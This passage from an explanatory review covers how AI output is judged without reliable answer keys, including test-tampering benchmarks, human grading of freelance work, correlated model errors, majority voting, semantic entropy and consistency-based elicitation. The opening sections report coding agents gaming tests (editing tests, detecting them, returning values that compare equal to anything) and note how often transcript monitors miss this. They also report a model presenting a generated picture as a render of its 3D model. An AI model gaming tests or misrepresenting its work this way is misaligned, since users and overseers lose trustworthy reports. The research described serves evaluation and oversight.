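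Zhong and colleagues made two versions of each of 349 SWE-bench tasks and 103 shorter programming problems. One version changes a single expected answer in the tests, and the other adds a test that contradicts an existing one. The agents could see and edit the tests, but they were told to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent that followed these instructions would fail, so every pass means an agent broke them.

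GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with a changed answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On the short problems with a changed answer, it passed only 2.9%. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that detected the test and returned a special answer, or that counted the test's calls and returned a different answer on the second. GPT-5 once created a value that counts as equal to any text, so that two contradictory tests both passed.

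Some of these tricks do more harm than others. In one case, Claude Sonnet 3.7 disobeyed its instructions by changing a deliberately wrong test, but the change made the test match what the software should do. Returning a value that compares equal to everything, by contrast, leaves a fault in the software itself. Editing tests accounted for more than 79% of the Claude models' passes on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, so comparing only overall rates misses a difference between models. Ordinary tasks can also be solved honestly, so the 76% does not mean that three quarters of GPT-5's passes on them are fake.

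The cheating rate depends heavily on the task's setup. On the short problems with contradictory tests, stricter wording cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, letting GPT-5 flag the problem for a person and quit cut its rate from 54% to 9%. Hiding the tests brought the rate close to zero, but the agents then solved fewer of the original, possible tasks. AI monitors that read the agents' transcripts caught only 42% to 65% of the cheating on SWE-bench tasks.

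Official SWE-bench runs hide the tests, so this weakness matters more in everyday programming, where an agent can usually open the test files. Someone who receives a patch with the message "all tests pass" can restore the original test files, rerun them, and look for code that mentions a particular test.

### Judging finished freelance work

Some work has no useful automatic test. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 freelance projects, including architectural drawings, animated advertisements and data analysis. Each has a client's brief, the files needed for the job, and the work a professional delivered. Half the projects took the professional more than 11.5 hours.

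Three people compare the AI system's work with the professional's. They decide by majority vote whether the AI system's work is at least as good and whether a reasonable client would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues had first tried detailed checklists for each project, but found that work could satisfy a checklist and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design.

The table combines scores from their paper, from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

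| Date | AI system | Projects judged at least as good |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | about 21% each |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The best score grew more than sixteenfold in 13 months, partly because of better tools and larger budgets. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives a limit of $30 per project for the first tests. By July, the Center for AI Safety allowed $50 per project, and $150 for Fable 5. The Center had also added a second agent that criticises each piece of work before submission.

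People notice things that a checklist or an AI judge can miss. For one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, supposedly made from its 3D model. It had actually made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge would discover this only by opening the 3D file.

The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that was meant to open such files, and adjusted it until its average matched the human verdicts on earlier models. The judge then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, where people gave it 6.3%, and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, where people gave it 8.3%. The Center says this happened because today's AI systems are poor at operating professional software, so the judge has the same weakness as the systems it grades.

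Human judges make mistakes too, and the published agreement figure says less about them than it seems to. Mazeika and colleagues report that their judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but nearly all the work failed. Two judges who each accepted one project in 40, chosen at random, would agree with probability

$$0.975^2 + 0.025^2 \approx 0.95.$$

Better evidence comes from comparisons between two AI systems, where judges could also call a tie. The judges picked opposite winners only 5.9% of the time, while random choices among the three options would produce 22%. Judges choosing at random with a 41% acceptance rate would agree only about half the time, so 94% agreement on the newest systems would be impressive.

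Judges spent an average of 11.4 minutes deciding whether work was acceptable, which is short for a project that took a professional several days. They may miss a wrong measurement that a builder would discover later. They also know which work is the professional's, which could bias them either way. Each project has only one professional's work, so nobody knows how often a second freelancer's work would pass. METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of human patches, so 100% may be the wrong figure to compare with 41.3%.

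The index leaves out projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team, so a score of 41.3% also does not mean that AI can do 41.3% of freelance work. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on such benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but they consider the tasks too self-contained to show that AI could take over a whole profession.

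Staff at Epoch AI tested models on tasks from their own jobs, including graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models earned 65% of the points on a scoring guide, which does not mean that they finished 65% of the tasks. A month later, Hong (2026) tested newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

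### When a biased test still ranks models correctly

Automatic tests run quickly, anyone can reuse them, and they normally give the same patch the same result each time. Human review is slow and expensive, and METR's maintainers rejected nearly a third of the patches that their own projects had merged. A company that wants to compare fifty versions of a model every week practically has to use automatic tests. METR says its results are no reason to stop using benchmarks to compare models.

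Whether such a comparison is right depends on who benefits from the test's mistakes. Suppose a model really succeeds on a share $t$ of tasks. The test passes a share $a$ of its good answers and a share $b$ of its bad ones. Its score is then

$$s = at + b(1-t) = b + (a-b)\,t.$$

If $a$ and $b$ are the same for every model, and $a$ is larger than $b$, the better model always gets the higher score. For example, with $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.3$, models that succeed on 20% and 40% of tasks score 42% and 54%. Both scores are too high, and the gap has shrunk from 20 points to 12, but the models are still ranked correctly.

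The test can rank models in the wrong order if $b$, the share of bad answers that pass, differs between them. Suppose a test passes every good answer. One model succeeds on 50% of tasks and the test passes 10% of its bad answers, so it scores 55%. Another succeeds on only 40% of tasks, but the test passes 40% of its bad answers, so it scores 64%. The do-nothing agent on τ-bench is an extreme case, since its whole score comes from exploiting the scoring rule. Memorised solutions have a similar effect if one model has seen more of them than another.

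The Center for AI Safety's judge ranked the models mostly in the right order. Its rank correlation with the human scores was 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect match. Assuming it never rejected good work, it accepted about 12% of GPT-5.5's bad work and 11% of Opus 4.8's. These rates are nearly equal, so they didn't change the order of the two models. The rate for earlier models was close to zero, so the judge overstated the new models' lead.

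In METR's study, the tests and the maintainers ranked the models differently. METR estimated the length of task, in human working time, that each model could complete half the time. Judged by the tests, GPT-5 came second of the five models at 39 minutes, ahead of Claude Opus 4 at 35 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 31. Judged by the maintainers, GPT-5 was joint last at 2 minutes, behind Opus 4 at 4 and 3.7 Sonnet at 6. METR warns that these estimates are unstable, but it also found that GPT-5's code quality, which the tests do not measure, was well below that of the Anthropic models.

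Wrong patches that pass the tests matter most when scores are close. Zhu and colleagues cite a study in which models could pass 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified's tasks with wrong patches, which was enough to make 24% of the top 50 places on the leaderboard incorrect. Such errors might erase a two-point lead but probably not a thirty-point one. Someone choosing between two models with similar scores can ask a maintainer to review passing patches from both, without saying which model wrote which, and compare the two acceptance rates.

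## How much agreement between models is worth

Asking a maintainer takes time, and many questions have no answer key. An easy substitute is to put the same question to several AI models, or to one model several times, and trust the answer if they agree. The value of that agreement depends on how reliable the models are and how often they make the same mistakes. A calculation about witnesses shows how much each factor matters.

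Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being true, and three witnesses then say it is true. Each witness is right 80% of the time, whether the claim is true or false, so a "yes" is four times as likely if the claim is true (0.8 against 0.2). By Bayes's rule, one "yes" multiplies the odds by four, from 1:9 to 4:9, which is a probability of 31%. If the witnesses err independently, three "yes" answers multiply the odds by $4^3 = 64$, and the probability rises to 88%. If two of the witnesses only repeat the third, their answers add no evidence, and the probability stays at 31%.

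Usually nobody knows whether the witnesses are independent. If there is an even chance that they are copies, the odds grow by a factor of

$$\frac{\tfrac12(0.8^3) + \tfrac12(0.8)}{\tfrac12(0.2^3) + \tfrac12(0.2)} = \frac{0.656}{0.104} \approx 6.3,$$

and the claim's probability is 41%. This is much closer to 31% than to 88% because the agreement is also evidence of copying. Copies always agree, while independent witnesses often don't, so three matching answers raise the chance that the witnesses are copies from 50% to 82%. A fourth "yes" would actually lower the claim's probability, to 40%, and ten would leave it at 34%.

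Witnesses who are no better than a coin multiply the odds by one. However many of them agree, the probability stays at 10%.

### What agreement adds to a witness's credibility

The philosopher C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that "relatively unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story" could make that story highly probable, because there are so many false stories that two people would rarely tell the same one by chance.

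*Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* describes a crime with ten suspects, one of whom, Smith, has a 10% chance of being guilty. Suppose each witness names the right person only 30% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. Three independent witnesses who all name Smith raise the probability of his guilt to 86%, although each of them is usually wrong. But if someone has framed Smith, so that every mistaken witness names him, a witness is more likely to name him when he is innocent (70%) than when he is guilty (30%). Three matching accusations then reduce the probability of his guilt to about 1%.

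Lewis also held that each witness must have some credibility to begin with. Laurence BonJour, in his coherentist period, denied this and thought that agreement between independent witnesses was enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the proof that Lewis was right, given the usual definition of independence. Write $A$ for the claim and $E_1, \dots, E_n$ for the reports that it is true. If the reports depend on one another only through the truth or falsity of $A$, then

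$$\frac{P(A \mid E_1,\dots,E_n)}{P(\neg A \mid E_1,\dots,E_n)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(\neg A)} \times \frac{P(E_1 \mid A)}{P(E_1 \mid \neg A)} \times \dots \times \frac{P(E_n \mid A)}{P(E_n \mid \neg A)}.$$

A report that leaves the probability of $A$ unchanged has a ratio of 1, and multiplying any number of such ratios still gives 1. Agreement between reports can therefore strengthen the case for $A$ only if the reports individually give it some support.

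Michael Huemer, who gave the first version of this proof in 1997, later changed his mind. In *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* he proposes a different definition, on which a single witness lacks credibility if his report leaves the probability unchanged when the other witness does not confirm it. Agreement can then raise the probability. But before the other witness reports, the probability is an average over the cases where he does and doesn't confirm the first report. If it rises in one case and stays the same in the other, the average rises too, so the single report is some evidence on its own.

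Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann (2003) and Erik Olsson (2005) proved that no score for coherence, or how well a set of claims fits together, can show in general how likely the set is to be true, even when the witnesses are independent and equally reliable. Bovens and Hartmann found two sets of three claims where one set is more likely to be true if the witnesses are fairly unreliable, and the other if they are more reliable. Any score that ranks one set above the other is therefore wrong at some level of reliability. Olsson notes that in simulations the more coherent set was usually the more probable one. So coherence is often a useful hint, but converting it into a probability requires knowing how reliable the sources are.

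### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

Engineers have long hoped to make software safer through *N-version programming*, in which several people each write the same program and the versions vote. The calculations in its favour assumed that the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

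Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each program used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor, and had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a separate program that they had good reason to trust.

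Six of the programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many, and eight failed together on two inputs. One program from Virginia and one from California failed together 325 times, while independence predicts about two.

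Some of the shared mistakes were easy to make independently. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results once the computer rounds. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later analysed the faults and concluded that minor differences in how the programmers worked would probably do little to prevent shared failures.

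Knight and Leveson said that voting may be less reliable than the theory predicts, but they did not conclude that it is useless. They said that more versions might make up for the difference, and that their result might not extend to other programs. Their finding is more damaging to a testing practice of the time, in which engineers ran two versions on many inputs and assumed the output was right whenever both agreed.

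According to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people are experimenting with multiple versions of a program again now that language models can write them with little effort. Whether this helps depends on how often the models make the same mistakes.

### Models that give the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how hundreds of models answered thousands of multiple-choice questions. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, so that two models would not seem alike just because both knew the answers. In a collection of 71 models, the two wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if chosen at random from the wrong options. In a second collection, with 349 models and more options per question, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

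Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this overlap, since two good models that both correctly answer a question with a wrong key would count as making the same error. Part of it could also arise because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Neither explanation makes it safer to assume that two models err independently.

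The value of agreement depends just as much on how often two models fail on the same question, which the 60% figure does not measure. If two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions, fail independently and choose wrong options at random, an answer they agree on is right 98% of the time. If they both fail on 12% of the questions (an invented figure) instead of 4%, and choose the same wrong option in 60% of those cases, an answer they agree on is right 91% of the time. That 9% error rate is lower than the 20% for either model alone, but higher than the 2% someone would expect if they assumed independence.

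Researchers often summarise shared errors as an *effective number* of independent voters. If $n$ models have errors of equal variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average error is $\sigma^2(1 + (n-1)\rho)/n$. A panel of independent models would have the same variance if it had

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

members. This can never exceed $1/\rho$. As *Odds Law* (2026) points out, a committee of a thousand with a correlation of 0.1 is worth only about ten independent voters.

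Measured correlations are often much higher than 0.1. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. Thirty estimates from one model were worth about 1.08 independent estimates, and thirty from different models would be worth about 1.65. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine judges was worth about two independent votes and did not meaningfully outperform its best single member.

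A majority vote can even be less accurate than the best model in it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not always select it. The comparison is slightly unfair to voting, because identifying the best model requires some known answers. But a user who has a few hundred known answers would do better to find the best model with them and use it than to poll all 15.

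Models' errors can also be highly correlated without the models sharing mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions, and cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. But the errors of two perfect forecasters would have a correlation of 1, because if both correctly give an event a 20% chance and it happens, both are off by the same 80 percentage points. Some of the 0.77 therefore comes from the unpredictability of the events rather than from shared mistakes, though it does show that asking all three models adds little to asking one.

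Agreement between different models can still be useful. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that agreement can pick out correct reasoning better than models trained to grade each step, and that combining models helps only as far as their errors differ. No measure of agreement can detect the errors in the "shared-error floor", the share of questions on which every model gives the same wrong answer. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) used the votes of 28 models on four tasks to work out how many votes to require before accepting an answer. The number depends on the measured pattern of errors and on whether it is worse to accept a wrong answer or to reject a right one. Measuring that pattern requires cases with known answers, which are an external anchor.

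### Judges that reward their own mistakes

A model that grades answers without a key has to rely on what it would have answered itself. Kim and colleagues used some models' answers as the key for grading the others. Each judge scored models weaker than itself too high, because it marked a wrong answer right whenever it had made the same mistake. It scored stronger models too low, because it marked their right answers wrong on the questions it had failed. Together, these errors make the models look closer in accuracy than they are.

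Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied whether judges also favour models that resemble them. They measured resemblance by how much two models' answers overlap beyond what their accuracy would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{observed}} - c_{\text{chance}}}{1 - c_{\text{chance}}}.$$

The correction is needed because two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of the questions even if their errors are independent.

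Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, and measured each model's true accuracy on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. The judge Qwen2.5-72B scored Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, at 71% and Llama-3.1-70B at 67%. Their accuracies on the multiple-choice questions were 41% and 51%, so the judge ranked them in the wrong order.

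Across all the pairs, judges gave higher scores to models more like themselves. With accuracy held constant, the correlation between score and similarity ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges. Choosing a judge from another company therefore does not remove this bias. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

Accuracy also raised the scores, and it had a larger effect with more capable judges, so the verdicts are still useful. They are most reliable when the two models differ widely in accuracy. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each combination of judge and model against known answers, because the size of the error depends on both.

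### When more votes make the error certain

Many systems ask one model the same question several times, with some randomness, and keep the most common answer. Researchers call this *self-consistency*. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that it raised the score of Google's PaLM-540B on a set of school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%, with 40 samples per problem.

A model's most common answer can be right even when most of its answers are wrong. If it gives the right answer 30% of the time and spreads the other 70% over many different wrong answers, the right one will almost always be the most common in a large sample. Calculations can go wrong in many ways, which tend to lead to different results, just as Lewis's false witnesses would tell different stories.

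The vote fails if the wrong answers coincide. Suppose the right answer has a 30% chance on each try, one wrong answer has a 50% chance, and the remaining 20% is spread over other answers. The table shows how the vote's result changes as the number of samples grows.

| Samples | Right answer gets more votes than the common wrong one | At least one sample is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 18% | 97% |
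| 40 | 6% | over 99.99% |
| 100 | 1% | over 99.99% |

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) gives a short proof that the chance of the vote picking the right answer falls toward zero as the number of samples grows. By the law of large numbers, the two answers' shares of the vote approach 30% and 50%, so with enough samples the wrong answer is almost certain to be ahead. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) notes that the chance that at least one sample is right rises toward 100% at the same time. Someone who can check answers, for instance by running a program, is therefore better off checking the samples than counting votes. Training that rewards a model for matching its own majority answer makes this wrong answer even more common.

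An average over many questions can hide the harm that voting does on some of them. Suppose a model takes a test of 100 questions. On 70 of them it gives the right answer 60% of the time, and on the other 30 it behaves as in the table. A single sample scores 51% on average, and a vote over many samples scores close to 70%. Voting raises the average by about 19 points but lowers the chance of a right answer on those 30 questions from 30% to nearly zero. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that, in general, as more samples are added, the vote's score approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right.

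*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting lowered small models' accuracy on most of a set of hard science problems. It also found that the amount of agreement among a few samples did not predict which problems voting would hurt.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared the same models with their reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. Unanimous answers from a model that reasons at length are therefore weaker evidence of correctness than they would be if its errors were scattered.

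Althoubi also tested methods that give more weight to answers in which the model seemed more confident. None of 280 combinations of method, model and question set did reliably better than a plain vote. Voting is a good default for someone who cannot check the answers. Anyone who replaces it can follow *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) and count separately the wrong answers the new method corrects and the right answers it spoils. A method that corrects 30 answers and spoils 25 has the same net gain as one that corrects 5 and spoils none, but it is much riskier for a user who was already getting right answers.

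### Errors that a model repeats every time

Disagreement among a model's own answers can also serve as a warning. The best-known method is *semantic entropy*, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2024. The model answers a question several times. A program then groups answers that have the same meaning, by testing whether each implies the other, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. If $p_i$ is the share of answers in group $i$, the semantic entropy is

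$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0. Ten that split evenly between two meanings give 1, and ten with different meanings give about 3.3. Higher entropy is more reason to doubt the answer.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this and other methods on science and trivia questions. An error counted as *self-consistent* if the model's main answer and 15 further samples all meant the same thing, and as inconsistent otherwise.

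Each method was rated by the probability that it gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing would get 0.5. Semantic entropy got 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones.

The low figures follow almost entirely from the definition. If all the answers mean the same thing, the entropy is zero, and no right answer can have lower entropy. In practice, it matters how many errors are of this kind. Tan and colleagues compared nine models of different sizes and found that larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. So as such models improve, this method cannot detect a growing share of their remaining errors.

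A second model can expose many self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues found that the larger Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Kim and colleagues found a higher rate, 60%, but they counted only questions that both models got wrong and that offered just three wrong options. Tan and colleagues included questions that the second model got right, and the answers were free text, which allows many more ways to be wrong. Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-70B are now old, and newer models may share more errors.

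Tan and colleagues also trained a small network, called a probe, to recognise errors from a model's internal activity. On self-consistent errors, it scored 0.75 to 0.86 when its training questions came from the same collection as the test, and 0.81 to 0.93 when it could also use the internal activity of a second model reading the answer. The probe was trained on answers already marked right or wrong, so part of its advantage over semantic entropy comes from these external labels, which semantic entropy does not have.

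Semantic entropy needs no answer key, so it is easy to use on new subjects. It is good at catching made-up names, dates and figures that change each time the model answers. A low score means only that the model would repeat its answer, which may still be wrong.

### Consistent players and forecasters

Some questions have answers that nobody can check yet. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr tested models on such questions in chess, forecasting and legal decisions by looking for logical contradictions among the models' answers (*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, 2023).

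Leela Chess Zero plays better than any person, so a person cannot reliably say whether its evaluation of a position is right. But if a position has no pawns and no possibility of castling, rotating the board cannot change who is winning. Fluri and colleagues tested 200,000 such positions. On a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, Leela's evaluations of a position and its rotated version differed by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of cases. In another position, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, then put the chance at 0% once Black had played that move. Even a beginner can see that at least one of those two evaluations must be wrong.

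They also asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases it refused, but would have granted bail if the suspect's criminal record had been worse.

A chess program that evaluates every position as a draw passes all the chess tests. Fixing one inconsistency may also leave others in place. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each forecasting question together with its opposite, serious contradictions between the two answers fell from 10.9% to 2.9% of cases, but serious differences between answers to rewordings of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

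Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, asked whether consistent forecasters are also more accurate. They used ten checks. One requires the probabilities of an event and its opposite to add up to 1. Another concerns conditional forecasts:

$$F(P) \times F(Q \text{ if } P) = F(P \text{ and } Q),$$

where $F$ is the probability that the forecaster gives. They measured a violation by the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against the inconsistent forecasts. For accuracy they used the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25.

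The results depended heavily on which check was used. In the table, a correlation near 1 means that the forecasters with the worst violations also made the worst forecasts.

| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional forecasts | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| An event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| "P or Q" | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

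Some of the correlation arises because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. But the models' error rates on a general knowledge test correlated with the Brier score at only 0.55 and 0.38. Consistency therefore seems to provide some information about accuracy beyond a model's general ability, although Paleka and colleagues tested only a limited range of forecasters, all from 2024 or earlier.

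Some checks are better guides to accuracy than others, partly because an ignorant forecaster cannot pass them. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who always answers 50% passes several checks, including the one about opposites. By their formulas, it passes seven of the ten. It fails the conditional check because $0.5 \times 0.5$ is not 0.5. On the questions from news articles, the three checks it fails are the ones that correlate most strongly with accuracy.

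A forecaster can pass all ten checks and still be wrong. Suppose one forecaster gives party A an 80% chance of winning the presidency, a 90% chance of winning the Senate if it does, and a 72% chance of winning both. Another gives the same figures for party B, party A's only rival. Both sets of forecasts are consistent, like the rival systems of belief in the alternative-systems objection. If party A wins the presidency, the first forecaster's Brier score on that question is 0.04 and the second's is 0.64.

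Paleka and colleagues also tried to improve GPT-4o-mini's forecasts by asking it several related questions and automatically adjusting the answers to be consistent with each other. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but they did not reliably become more accurate or do better on other checks.

The tests are most useful for questions whose outcomes are years away. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 checks on events up to 2028, which anyone can run on a new forecaster today. A forecaster that fails many of them has certainly made mistakes. If a forecaster passes, the next thing to look at is its record on questions that were resolved after its training data ended.

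## When a system is trained to be consistent

Paleka and colleagues made a model's forecasts consistent after the model had produced them. A developer can go further and train the model itself to pass a consistency check, which changes what a pass assures.

Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and a check passes 90% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. An answer that passes is right 90% of the time. The developer then trains the model until 99% of its answers pass. If the model has learned to get nearly every question right, nearly all the answers that pass are right. If it still gets half the questions wrong but has learned to give wrong answers that pass, about half of the answers that pass are wrong. The pass rate is 99% in both cases, so the developer can tell them apart only with evidence that wasn't used in training.

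Developers still have a good reason to train models this way, because correct labels are expensive and nobody can supply them for questions that people can't answer reliably.

### Searching for truth inside a model

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find out what a model has learned is true, even when it writes something false. Their method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" cannot both be the right answer to a clear question.

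For each question, a program shows the model two versions, such as "Is 22 + 59 = 237? Yes" and the same question with "No". It records the model's internal activity for each version as a list of numbers. It then subtracts the average of all the "Yes" lists from each "Yes" list, and does the same for "No", so that the final word alone does not separate the two groups. A small probe turns each list into a probability that the version is true. With $p^+$ for the "Yes" version and $p^-$ for the "No" version, training adjusts the probe to make the average of this loss as small as possible:

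$$L = (p^+ + p^- - 1)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when one of them is close to 0. Without the second term, a probe that always returned 0.5 would have a perfect score.

The loss depends only on the sum of the two probabilities and on the smaller one, so swapping them doesn't change it. A probe that gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.1 to "No" has a loss of 0.01 on that question, and so does a probe that gives 0.1 to "Yes" and 0.9 to "No". If a probe's two probabilities always add up to 1, reversing the sign of all its weights swaps them on every question. A probe that labeled every statement correctly would then label every statement incorrectly, with the same loss.

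Burns and colleagues therefore scored each probe in both directions and reported the higher accuracy. They also suggest using conjunctions to settle the direction without labels. If A comes from one group of statements and B from the other, one of them is false, so "A and B" is false too, and the group it falls into is the false one. A few known answers would also settle the direction. With a probe that is right 71% of the time, a single known answer picks the wrong direction 29% of the time, and a majority vote of eleven known answers picks it about 7% of the time.

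CCS does recover some information about which answers are correct. Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, it was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. In another test, Burns and colleagues preceded each new question with questions that had been answered wrongly. The accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

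But truth is far from the only feature that satisfies the loss, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023). Take any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as having an odd number of words. Let $h(q)$ be 1 if question $q$ has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose the probe returns

$$p^+ = h(q), \qquad p^- = 1 - h(q).$$

The two values always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so the loss is 0, the lowest possible value. A set of 1,000 questions has $2^{1000}$ possible labellings, and every one of them can have a loss of 0. By contrast, the linearity test on three bits excluded 248 of the 256 functions.

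In practice the probe can use only features that stand out in the model's internal activity, which narrows the choice. Truth is often one of these features, but there are others. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, CCS could detect whether a character in the prompt agreed with an answer, or whether the text contained irrelevant extra words. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) tries to fix this by sorting the pairs into clusters and subtracting each cluster's average. This can remove a distracting feature that separates the clusters, but the next most prominent feature may not be truth either.

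### Labels that predict one another

*Internal coherence maximization* (ICM), which Wen, Ankner and colleagues presented in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), makes a stronger demand. The labels must not contradict one another, and the model must also find each label easy to predict from all the others. For labels $y_i$ on items $x_i$, the score is

$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{ all other labelled items}) \;-\; (\text{number of contradictions}),$$

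where $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts.

One example from the ICM paper has four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, hacking a program's tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than hacking the tests. Labelling them false, true, false, true avoids contradictions, and so does true, false, true, false. But the first labelling is much more predictable to a model that has learned from ordinary text what "harmless" means. ICM can therefore select between these opposite labellings, which the CCS loss cannot do.

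Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few items, usually eight, and remove any contradictions.
2. Pick another item, preferably one with a logical link to items that already have labels.
3. Show the model the labelled items as examples, and take the label it considers more likely for the new one.
4. If the new label contradicts an old one, try the consistent combinations for that pair and keep the one with the best score.
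5. Keep the change if it raises $U$. If it lowers $U$ by $d$, keep it with probability $e^{-d/T}$, where $T$ shrinks as the search goes on, so that later steps accept fewer setbacks.
6. Repeat from step 2, which may also revise earlier labels.

The developer can then train the model on the finished labels. The table gives the accuracy of models from the Llama 3 family after this training, except in the last row, where the labels were given as examples instead.

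| Task | CCS | ICM | Labels from people or an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school maths problem right? (GSM8K) | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Is this claim true or a common misconception? (TruthfulQA) | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | not tested | 79.7% | 80.5% |

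On Alpaca, ICM beat human labels, but each of these came from one person, while the test labels came from a vote of four. On the blog posts, human judges were right only 60% of the time. Wen and colleagues also used ICM's labels to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it matched one trained on Anthropic's human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code.

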